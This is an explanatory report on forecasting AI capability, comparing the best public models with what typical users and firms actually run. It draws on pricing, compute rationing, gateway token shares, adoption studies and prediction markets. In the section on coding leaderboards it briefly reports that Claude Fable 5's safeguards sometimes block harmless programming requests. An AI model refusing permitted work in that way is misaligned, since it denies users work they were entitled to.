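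Prices also encourage the use of smaller models. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 8 ECI points more than Kimi K2.6 but cost 7.5 times as much per output token. Epoch guesses that OpenAI keeps half the price as profit while Moonshot sells K2.6 almost at cost, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to run. The higher price may be worth paying for difficult programming but not for rewriting an email.

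Developers were rationing computing power in spring 2026. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its video model Sora partly to free up chips and set daily limits for some subscribers, while Anthropic restricted use during busy weekday hours. Google had limited free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in demand the previous November. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that, even with record investment, the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet demand. Epoch noted in May that chip rental prices had risen about 30% that year.

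The world as a whole may not have been short of chips. Epoch cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. With eight input tokens for every output token, under 0.6 billion of those are output tokens, while the GB200 and GB300 chips alone could produce 20 billion a second. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, as Epoch estimates, demand would take more than three years to catch up.

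Demand from programming could immediately exceed what the chips can supply. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as staff at Apple or Meta do, they would need between 0.2 and 4 billion output tokens a second, but the chips can supply only 0.5 billion when agents work with very long texts. The supply figure for long texts is now the more relevant one, because Quilici and colleagues report that long agent sessions dominate the traffic on production systems. A single company can also run short while chips elsewhere are idle or busy with other work.

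The typical user could still get a better model each year during a computing shortage. Epoch expects everyday users to move to smaller models, but also expects those models to match today's frontier quickly as methods improve. The largest models would go to people whose work justified the price, which would widen the gap between typical deployed capability and the public frontier. How much the gap widens also depends on which models customers choose when they have a choice.

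The shortage could also end. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing power they forecast served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the recent trend continues, the leading developers' combined revenue would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If demand grows no faster than that, companies may have spare chips and could offer larger models to far more people.

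## What people and firms actually use

Typical deployed capability is a weighted median. To calculate it for a given month, list every use of AI, note the capability of the system behind each one, and give each use a weight. Then go through the uses from the weakest system to the strongest, adding up the weights, and stop on reaching half of the total. If W is the total weight and W(c) is the weight of all uses on systems with capability c or less, then

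typical capability = the smallest c for which W(c) ≥ W / 2.

The weight can be the number of tokens, the money paid or the value of the finished task. To count users instead, give each person one vote and divide it among everything that person does with AI. These choices can give four different answers for the same month, as in this invented example:

| System (invented figures) | ECI | Users | Tokens | Spending | Value of tasks |
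|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot | 140 | 70% | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| Cheap model built into other companies' apps | 148 | 5% | 45% | 10% | 15% |
| Paid chatbot | 155 | 20% | 15% | 45% | 20% |
| Frontier model working as an agent | 165 | 5% | 25% | 45% | 55% |
| **Weighted median** | | **140** | **148** | **155** | **165** |

The claim that typical AI has passed 150 would be true of the medians weighted by spending and value, but not of those weighted by users and tokens. A median can also shift sharply after a small change in shares. If six percentage points of the value moved from the frontier model to the paid chatbot, the value-weighted median would drop from 165 to 155. Forecasting the shares along with the median is therefore safer.

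The right way to weight models depends on the question. Weighting by users shows what an ordinary person's AI can do. Weighting by tokens comes closest to showing how providers use their chips, and weighting by spending comes closest to showing what earns developers money. Effects on economic output depend on the value of the tasks, which nobody records. Spending is a poor substitute for that value, because people may get a lot from a free answer and nothing from an expensive agent.

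### What free users get

Most people use whichever model a service gives them. The Decoder notes that ChatGPT users largely ignored the menu for switching models. Benedict Evans, an analyst quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that at least 90% of users do not pay. The median ChatGPT user therefore has a free account, and OpenAI's choice of default model for free accounts largely determines what that person's AI can do.

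When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a program called a router decided whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer each message. OpenAI trained the router partly on which answers people preferred and when they switched models themselves. In December, Gizmodo reported, the company stopped this automatic switching for free accounts and for Go, a low-priced subscription. These users then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected reasoning from a menu.

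Many people who have access to reasoning don't select it. Soon after GPT-5 came out, one in four paying users was asking for the more thorough answers, according to Fast Company (2025). OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that 14% of active ChatGPT Enterprise users, whose employers pay for the service, had never used reasoning at all. The share who use it routinely must be smaller than the remaining 86%, because that figure includes people who have used it only once.

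In August 2026, free and Go users got GPT-5.6 Luna as their default, while Plus and Pro subscribers got the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) also announced unlimited text chats for free users and a Think button that gives Luna more time on hard questions. Two months later, GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-5.6 Luna as the free default. 凤凰网's *一觉醒来，面向12亿用户GPT-6直接免费，OpenAI成“豆包”了* (2026), a Chinese news report on that launch, shows GPT-6 Luna below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, both cheap models from rival companies, on a general intelligence index. The new default was even further behind the public frontier.

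The gap between free and paid models depends on the task. The 18 ECI points between GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Pro amount to roughly 15 months of progress at the recent rate. On everyday factual questions the gap can be much smaller. When OpenAI tested Luna and Sol on financial, medical and legal questions, Luna gave 62% fewer answers with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol gave 68% fewer, so Luna gave faulty answers only about a fifth more often than Sol. OpenAI ran this test itself, and it covered the kind of question on which a small model that can search the web should do well.

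The model a person gets can also change during the day. With GPT-5.5, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours before ChatGPT switched them to a mini version, according to OpenAI. Free users had a lower limit that varied with demand. A survey asking people which model they use would miss these switches, since most people would not notice them.

### What developers and companies choose

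Companies that build AI into their products usually pay by the token. Some buy through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to models from many developers. Gateways publish which models their customers choose, which provides the best public data on each model's share of tokens.

In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues from the gateway OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z analysed records of more than 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens. They could see the model, the time and the number of tokens, but not the text. Open-weight models grew to about a third of all tokens by late 2025, and the paper described roughly 30% as the equilibrium. But the investor Tunguz put the open-weight share at 69% by the middle of 2026, and Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten with the most tokens in August.

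Vercel, which runs another gateway, publishes data on spending as well as tokens. The figures up to July come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and those for August come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
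| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that open-weight models' share of tokens had passed 70%. They had taken over this market by token count within half a year, but closed models still dominated spending in August. In July, Anthropic's models processed 30% of the gateway's tokens but accounted for 65% of the spending, because their average token cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from other providers.

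Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that in June only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production. Yet open-weight models processed 29% of all tokens that month, so a minority of heavy users probably accounted for most of that volume.

Vercel values every request at the list price, although large customers may get discounts. It also counts only four Chinese developers as open-weight (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so the true open-weight share is probably somewhat higher.

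The platform measured can affect estimates of open-weight model use as much as how usage is weighted. On the data platform Databricks, open-weight models processed 7.3% of enterprise customers' tokens in July, a fifth of their share on Vercel that month. By November, their share on Databricks had risen to 30.9% (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). Use of open-weight models is growing quickly on both platforms, but the estimates of how common it is differ widely.

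Neither platform represents the whole market. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, processed over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice what OpenAI's service for programmers handled in late March. Vercel's gateway handles tens of trillions of tokens a month, about what OpenAI's service handled in a few days. Gateway users also tend to want to switch models easily. The data would not include a bank with a long contract with one developer, or someone using the ChatGPT app.

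In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all the available measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise". By November, Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customers' customised models alone. These models complicate any estimate of typical capability because a company's private version has no public benchmark score. It may be better than the original at the company's own task and worse at everything else.

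Token counts can also mislead about how often people choose a model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot designed for long agent work, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as Kimi K2.5, so one request to K3 counts as much as twelve to K2.5. Free offers inflate the counts too. According to Dataconomy, promotions raised the volume of MiniMax M2.5 when it was new. Programming grew from 11% to over half of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025, so the model behind the median token is close to what a programmer uses and may be a poor guide to what other people, such as teachers, use.

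A rise in open-weight use can raise or lower typical capability, depending on which models people switch from and to. Kimi K3, for example, scores well above GPT-5.5 Instant on the ECI. A company would use a more capable model if it moved from a small closed model to K3, but a less capable one if it moved from Claude Fable 5 to a small DeepSeek model. On Vercel's gateway in July, DeepSeek gained most of its share from Google in consumer services such as personal assistants, while K3's volume was almost entirely new.

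Many companies choose a weaker model on purpose. In *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026), Dhruv Amin, co-founder of a company that makes software for building apps, argues that most agent work isn't hard and that using a frontier model for it is wasteful. The head of the software company DevRev told Gillin that open-weight and frontier models were almost equally accurate on its benchmark of business tasks. Where that is true, these customers have no reason to switch when the public frontier advances, and the gap between the best model and the typical one can widen without making them worse off.

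### Old models in service

Chat services retire models quickly. OpenAI has removed older models from ChatGPT after 30 days' notice while leaving them available to programmers. Programmers can keep using an old model for much longer, but on Vercel's gateway, 81% of tokens in July ran on models that the gateway had not offered six months earlier.

Some old models are still gaining traffic because they are cheap. GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in the GPT-5 family released in August 2025, accounted for 85% of the volume that OpenAI added on the gateway in July 2026. Its price per token was a sixth of the gateway's average. A forecaster who assumes everyone moves to the newest model would overestimate the capability of the model handling this traffic.

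Model turnover is probably slower outside Vercel's AI Gateway. Switching models on the gateway takes one line of code, and Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that customers with high-volume workloads used more than 30 different models on average. A company that has to retest its product before each switch has a reason to keep its current model.

### The same model, used differently

The weighted median doesn't reflect differences in how people use the same model. These include the scaffolding, what the model has permission to do, and what the person thinks to ask.

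OpenAI measured one part of this difference among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all pay for the same models. It counted reasoning tokens, the text a model produces before it answers, as a measure of how deeply people used ChatGPT. Users at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user and almost three times as many per message, so they must also have sent more than twice as many messages. OpenAI's own staff used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber, and more than five times as many per message.

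The staff figure compares an average with a median. A few very heavy users can raise an average a lot without affecting a median, so part of the 15-fold difference may be due to the choice of statistic. But the figure leaves out Codex, the programming agent that OpenAI's engineers and researchers use most, and the subscriber figures leave out the more expensive Pro plan. Differences in spending can be even larger. Blake cites a 281-fold gap between the median and the 99th-percentile user in companies, although the figure comes from Portal26, which sells tools for controlling such spending.

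OpenAI calls the difference between what AI can do and what people do with it a "capability overhang". It argues that people need training and better access to tools, and in the same document it promotes its programme offering both to governments. Evans argues instead that if people use ChatGPT only a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an average day, the product does not yet fit their needs, and that talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting this.

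Reasoning tokens measure how much reasoning the model did, not how much the person gained, so they cannot settle this dispute. Someone who asks for a recipe doesn't need ten minutes of reasoning. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work suits AI would both use more features and save more time, even if training had no effect. A fair test would give training and the best models to randomly chosen users and compare their work with everyone else's.

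*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how much independence people give AI agents. It analyses sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies built on Claude. One measure is turn length, the time Claude works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

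The longest turns grew smoothly, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that better models cannot fully explain the growth and that existing models can handle more independence than people give them. New users let Claude act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests they were watching its work and stepping in when necessary.

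This is good evidence that habits change more slowly than models, but it doesn't measure how much capability goes unused. A turn may be short because the task was short or because a better model finished it sooner. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours for a 50% success rate. Anthropic points out that this figure isn't comparable with a 45-minute turn, because METR's figure is the time a human would need and Anthropic's is the time Claude worked. New and experienced users may also differ partly because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach their 750th session.

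The reasons for stopping show what limits an agent in practice. When Claude stopped by itself, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches, 12% to ask for missing passwords or access, and 11% to get approval. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct something (32%). A more capable model might need fewer corrections, but it would still need someone to give it access.

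When a user base grows quickly, average use per person can fall even while every existing user learns to do more. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects that the newcomers were part of the reason. Suppose a hundred experienced users each give an agent 40 minutes of work a day. If they increase to 45 minutes while a hundred beginners join at 10 minutes each, the average falls from 40 minutes to 27.5.

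### How many people and firms use AI

A median over users leaves out everyone who doesn't use AI, so a forecaster also needs to know how many people and firms do. In the Census Bureau's survey, about a quarter of US businesses use AI. Gallup found that 16% of US employees used it daily at work in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2026 and 1 billion in August. By October the figure was 1.2 billion, or about one in seven people in the world.

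These numbers are compatible because they measure different things. A business can count as a user when only a few of its employees use AI, and a weekly user may have asked a single question. None of them shows which model people used. They do show that the median American employee does not use AI daily, so a median over all employees would be lower than a median over users alone.

Some people, at the other extreme, work with AI for much of the week. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. One such programmer and one person who asks ChatGPT about the weather every Sunday each count as one weekly user, but the programmer accounts for nearly all of their combined use.

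Countries differ in how many people use AI and in how they use it, and the two do not always go together. OpenAI reports that nearly one in five Argentines use ChatGPT every week. The share is similar in Ireland, a much richer country, where over a million of a little over five million people use it weekly. Among the more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, Plus subscribers in the leading countries use three times as much reasoning per person as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest averages.

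Part of that result may be a selection effect. A Plus subscription costs $20 a month, a larger share of income in Pakistan than in the Netherlands, so Pakistani subscribers are more likely to have a serious use for it. Countries also differ more in programming than in information or creative media. People in Singapore send over three times as many programming messages as people in a typical country, while the leading countries for the other two uses are only 46% above the typical country.

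### The argument that adoption is slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish four stages: researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, individuals adopt those products, and the whole economy reorganises around them. Very fast progress in the laboratory may not speed up the last stage, because people, organisations and laws change at their own pace. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that counting the people who have tried AI exaggerates adoption, because many of them use it very little.

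Electricity is the standard historical example. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, according to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). They reached about half only around 1920. Factories were laid out around a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and replacing that engine with one large electric motor brought little benefit. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Computers followed a similar course. Businesses were buying them in large numbers by the 1980s, but American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

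One reply is that software reaches its users quickly. A factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild, whereas OpenAI can replace the free model for hundreds of millions of people in a few weeks. Businesses can also change models quickly. In July, three quarters of the larger teams on Vercel's gateway changed at least a tenth of their mix of models within a month. When Claude Fable 5 returned after its three-week suspension, daily use was almost exactly the same as before, although nine in ten of the teams using it were new to it.

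Companies can switch models quickly, as this reply says, but changing how they work takes longer. A company that already has a customer chatbot can give it a better model in an afternoon. It takes much longer to decide that an agent may issue refunds, connect it to the payment system and retrain the staff who handled those refunds. The longest turns in Anthropic's data lengthened smoothly, which fits this explanation. If people had adjusted their habits to each new model at once, the length of those turns should have jumped with every release.

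Another reply is that AI agents can do the slow part themselves. An agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27% named the cost of computing as a main difficulty with open-weight models, 26% named security, privacy or legal compliance, 24% maintenance, and 23% the complexity of installing and running them. Only 17% thought the models were not good enough. An agent could take over much of the maintenance and installation, but it can't approve its own access to patient records, and it raises computing costs.

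So far, agents have spread mainly where they were already easy to integrate. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions Anthropic sampled, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers keep their work in files that an agent can read, test and restore after a mistake. The reply would be much stronger if agents became common in fields without those advantages, such as hospital administration.

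A third reply is that AI developers are the first to adopt their own models. Their staff know what the models can do, work mostly on software, and can change their own company's rules. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. OpenAI's staff use reasoning far more than its typical customers do. This is weak evidence about how soon a bank or a school will adopt AI, because those organisations lack these advantages. But it shows that slow adoption in the wider economy need not slow the use of AI in AI research.

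## Turning a forecast of the best model into a forecast of the typical one

Most forecasts of AI capability are about the best model, but people who plan for effects on jobs or schools need to know about the typical one. A forecaster can convert a forecast of the best model into a forecast of the typical one by adding delays. The first step is to check which of the two the original forecast is about.

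### Feasible, on sale or in use

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers when AI would reach various milestones. For 39 tasks, respondents estimated when one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for the task within a year if it wanted to. That date can come before any model, released or unreleased, does the task.

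One task was solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and the combined forecast reached even odds around 2050. Mills reports in Axios that an Anthropic mathematician has since used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. That is enough to answer a question about what a laboratory could build, but not one about what the public can use. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) worded its question so that the answer doesn't depend on release. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040.

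The 2023 survey also shows how much wording can change an answer. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations, even though occupations consist of tasks.

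Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are 69 years apart. Some respondents may have included adoption time despite the instruction. But the questions also differed in other ways, so the 69 years are not an estimate of adoption time. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations had them first consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The form of the question also had a large effect. For all tasks, people who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

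The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its expert panel from April and May 2026. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding forecasting record, expected it in 2047. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The forecasts therefore concern when such a system will be commercially available, rather than when it will first exist or be used.

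The forecast date is when most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, which could be some time after the system goes on sale. The median of 2050 also assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Including the other 20% moves the date by which the chance reaches 50% to roughly 2057, based on interpolating between the experts' median and their 75% date of 2065.

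The superforecasters' date of 2047 matches the 2023 date for all tasks only by coincidence. The older definition included physical work and required machines to be cheaper than people, but it counted a machine as soon as one was feasible.

The LEAP panel answers a separate question about how much people will use AI. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that the experts expect the AI-assisted share of American work hours to rise from 4.1% to 18% by 2030. This forecast could come true even if the models don't improve.

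Other questions resolve at an earlier stage than sale. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolves on the date when someone first publicly describes a qualifying system in a talk, paper or press release. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car and score well on two benchmarks, but a credible statement by the developer is enough, and nobody else has to be able to use the system. In 2026, the median on Metaculus was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. That median is about twenty years earlier than the expert panel's, but the gap doesn't measure the lag between existence and sale because the criteria and the forecasters both differ.

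The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone depends only on what happens inside one company, and outsiders might not learn of it for months.

### Questions that depend on release

After a data leak on 26 March 2026 revealed Claude Mythos, traders could bet on its release date. Under the rules of Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by* market, an open trial or open waiting list counted as a release, but private access did not. The access Anthropic gave selected partners on 7 April therefore didn't count.

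A similar contract on the exchange Kalshi required the public release of "a model called Mythos". According to Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos*, a release limited to an expensive subscription was enough, so the contract tracked the public frontier rather than cheap access. ClearMarket listed a 21% chance of release before 1 July.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. The 21% forecast depended on the model's name, so it did not give the chance that the public would get a model of this class by July. Polymarket's wording was broader because it also counted a model with another name if Anthropic or credible reports confirmed that it was the same model.

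Three days later, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on government orders, and Polymarket opened a new question, *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by* (2026). Access can end, so asking when a model first becomes available is different from asking whether it stays available.

Another Kalshi contract pays out on the company whose model leads the coding table of the benchmark LiveBench on 31 December 2026. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that in August traders gave Anthropic, then in the lead with Fable 5, an almost 60% chance. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 37%, and seven of them thought a new OpenAI coding model was the thing most likely to change the outcome. The panel also gave 9.5% to companies that Kalshi hadn't listed. If one of those companies led the table, every contract would pay nothing.

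A developer with a much better model can still lose this bet by not releasing it in time. Some experts believed that Fable 5's score already included the effect of its safeguards, which sometimes block harmless programming requests. If so, the table measures the performance customers get with the safeguards on, rather than what the model could do without them.

### Simple agents and the best agents

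*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives two forecasts for the start of 2026, one for frontier models in a simple agent with little tuning and one for the best agents anyone would publish. Both are about the public frontier, because the method starts from the date of a model's public release. The difference between them is the performance a user misses by running a strong model in a simple agent instead of the best published one.

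The method has two steps. The first fits a straight line through the Elo ratings of the best models over time. These are chess-style ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The second step fits an S-shaped curve from Elo to the benchmark score:

Elo = c × date + d, and score = σ(e × Elo + f),

where σ is the same function as in the ECI and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on 38 existing models by fitting it to older ones and predicting newer ones. Its typical error for frontier models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from dates. Another measure of general capability did slightly better than Elo, but Elo ratings were available for almost every public model.

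Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in a simple agent with two command shells and a file editor. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real projects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% in this agent, while another team's specialised agent solved 62% with the same model. They also made forecasts for Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where a score of 1 matches human experts.

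| Benchmark | Forecast for simple agents | Forecast for best agents | Best result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The RE-Bench figure covers only five of the seven problems. For the best agents, the forecast was 6 points too high on programming and 16 points too low on hacking. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* was also too high on programming. It predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

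The forecast for simple agents was much further off. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes a test of current models in the same small agent, which the developers of SWE-bench call a simple loop with no special tools. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, and even the tenth-placed model, the small Claude Haiku 4.5, solved 70%. Pimpale and colleagues had expected careful tuning to add 33 points, but the best result at the end of 2025 was only about 4 points above Opus 4.5's score with the simple agent.

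They had warned in their paper that the method left out reasoning models, and this omission probably explains much of the error. A reasoning model can plan, test and correct its own work, which earlier models did only with the help of a specialised agent. The comparison isn't exact, because most of the models in the February test ran on high reasoning settings, which use extra computation that the original simple agent did not use.

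The forecasts of dates had the same problem. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 and simple agents to do so in January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows that Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% in a simple agent by 1 September 2026, at least 16 months before the date forecast for simple agents to reach 90%. The date for the best agents depends on whether models with restricted access count. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 93.9% for Claude Mythos, which only selected partners could use, and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

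A forecaster who assumed that ordinary users would always trail expert users by two years would have been badly wrong, because the models themselves removed most of that delay.

### Adding up the delays

The simplest conversion adds the delays between a model's first use inside a developer and its use by typical people:

date of typical use = date inside a developer + release gap + time to cheap availability + adoption time.

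Each term needs a range. Suppose a forecaster expects a developer's internal models to gain a new ability during 2027. The cases described earlier support a range of about 2 to 6 months for the release gap.

A forecaster can estimate how long frontier capability takes to become cheaply available by finding the first small, cheaper model that matched each frontier model in Epoch AI's scores. OpenAI's o4-mini overtook o1 after 120 days. Google's Gemini 3 Flash overtook GPT-5 after 132 days and o3 after 245. Based on these gaps, 4 to 8 months is a reasonable range. solresol guesses 6 to 9 months, but also gives examples of 3 and 5 months.

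Adoption time depends on what "typical" means. Gemini 3 Flash offered GPT-5's level cheaply from December 2025, but GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI's fast chat model released in May 2026, was 6 points below that level. People who used OpenAI's fast model therefore had to wait at least 139 days after a cheap model of that level became available elsewhere. An adoption time of 4 to 12 months for the median chatbot user allows for this delay.

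Changing how people work takes longer. If the AI-assisted share of work hours follows an S-curve through the panel's figures of 4.1% and 18%, going from 18% to 50% takes almost as long as going from 4.1% to 18%. Counting from 2025, the share would reach 50% in the mid-2030s. These figures cover any use of AI rather than one particular ability, so they are only a rough guide. We assume that adoption for half of the suitable office work takes 2 to 10 years.

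| Stage | Time added | Central date | Range if delays are independent | Range if all are short or long together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists inside a developer | – | July 2027 | Jan 2027 to Jan 2028 | Jan 2027 to Jan 2028 |
| Public can use it | 2 to 6 months | Nov 2027 | Apr 2027 to May 2028 | Mar 2027 to July 2028 |
| Cheap model can do it | 4 to 8 months | May 2028 | Oct 2027 to Nov 2028 | July 2027 to Mar 2029 |
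| Median chatbot user has it | 4 to 12 months | Jan 2029 | May 2028 to Aug 2029 | Nov 2027 to Mar 2030 |
| Half of suitable office work uses it | 2 to 10 years after a cheap model | May 2034 | Apr 2030 to May 2038 | July 2029 to Mar 2039 |

The last column adds up the low ends and the high ends separately. The range for the median chatbot user is 28 months wide, more than twice the 12 months for the first stage. Adding the ends assumes that a long delay at one stage always comes with long delays at the others.

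If the delays are independent, a long one often coincides with a short one and they partly cancel. The half-widths then combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. For the median chatbot user they are 6, 2, 2 and 4 months, so the combined half-width is

√(6² + 2² + 2² + 4²) = √60 ≈ 7.7 months,

and the whole range is about 15 months wide.

The true spread depends on how the delays are related. A chip shortage can lengthen several at once by postponing a release, keeping prices high and leaving free users with a smaller model. Rapid progress in efficiency shortens several at once. Other causes make the delays offset each other. For example, a developer that holds a model back for six months can spend that time distilling it, and may then offer a cheap version on the day of release, with no further wait after the long release gap.

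The calculation also treats each range as symmetrical, but a delay can't be less than zero and can last for years. A delay can therefore exceed its estimate by more than it can fall short of it, so the central dates in the table are probably somewhat too early.

### The longest delay and overlapping steps

For office work, adoption accounts for nearly all the uncertainty. Its half-width is 48 months, compared with 48.5 for all the terms combined. If a forecaster knew exactly when the model would exist, be released and become cheap, the range would shrink by only half a month at each end. Halving the uncertainty about adoption would shrink it by almost two years at each end. Someone forecasting effects on office work should therefore put most of their effort into adoption, even though there are far more data on benchmarks.

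The forecast date for a capability's first appearance inside the developer can also be the largest source of error, especially when progress changes speed. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The best public model in April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 127. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, the public frontier would have reached 150 in early 2028, but GPT-5 reached it in August 2025. This error of two and a half years is longer than any delay in the table except the one for office work.

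Adding delays can also overstate the total lag, because the steps overlap. The developer of a small model can learn from closed frontier models without waiting for a large open-weight model to match them first. solresol adds 4 to 8 months for open-weight models to catch up and 10 to 20 more for the capability to fit on a gaming chip, for a total of 14 to 28 months. When Epoch AI measured the whole lag directly in August 2025, it found only 6 to 12 months. More recent scores suggest a lag of over a year, so the two estimates may now be closer, but measuring the whole lag directly is still safer than adding up the steps.

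solresol then adds another 12 months for ordinary office computers, giving 26 to 40 months. The range is still 14 months wide, as if the last delay were known exactly. A guessed delay should widen the range more than a measured one.

A cheaper model can also reach a capability level before a larger one does. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes a report from 3 September that Google had released three of its cheaper Flash models in six weeks while updates to its larger Pro models seemed to be on hold. If a Flash model is the first from any company to reach some level, that level is available at a low price as soon as the model is released.

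A company that has already connected an agent to its records can adopt a new ability almost immediately. The 2 to 10 years in the example apply to companies that still have to make that connection.

### Events that change the delays

A developer can decide never to release a model, in which case the release gap has no end and the sum gives no date. The solution is to follow a capability instead of a particular model. The public gets a capability when the first developer to have it on sale releases it, so

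public date = the earliest value of (internal date + release gap) among all developers.

When one developer withholds a model, the public waits only until a rival releases an equally good one, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 for some hacking tasks. If every leading developer withholds its best models, or a government restricts them all, rivals no longer limit the delay.

A possible ban is better treated as a separate scenario than as a reason to widen the range of release dates. Suppose there is a 75% chance that a model comes out after 4 months and a 25% chance that a government blocks it for 24 months. The average delay is 9 months, but the model does not come out after 9 months in either scenario. A forecaster should give both dates with their probabilities. The possibility that access is later withdrawn, as happened with Fable 5, should also be a separate scenario with its own probability.

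A chip shortage has a more gradual effect. It may not delay a new model's release, but it may keep the model limited to expensive subscriptions for longer. A release would then be a poor signal that typical users will soon get something better. Developers were already rationing computing power in the period the table covers, so the delays it lists could shorten if supply catches up with demand.

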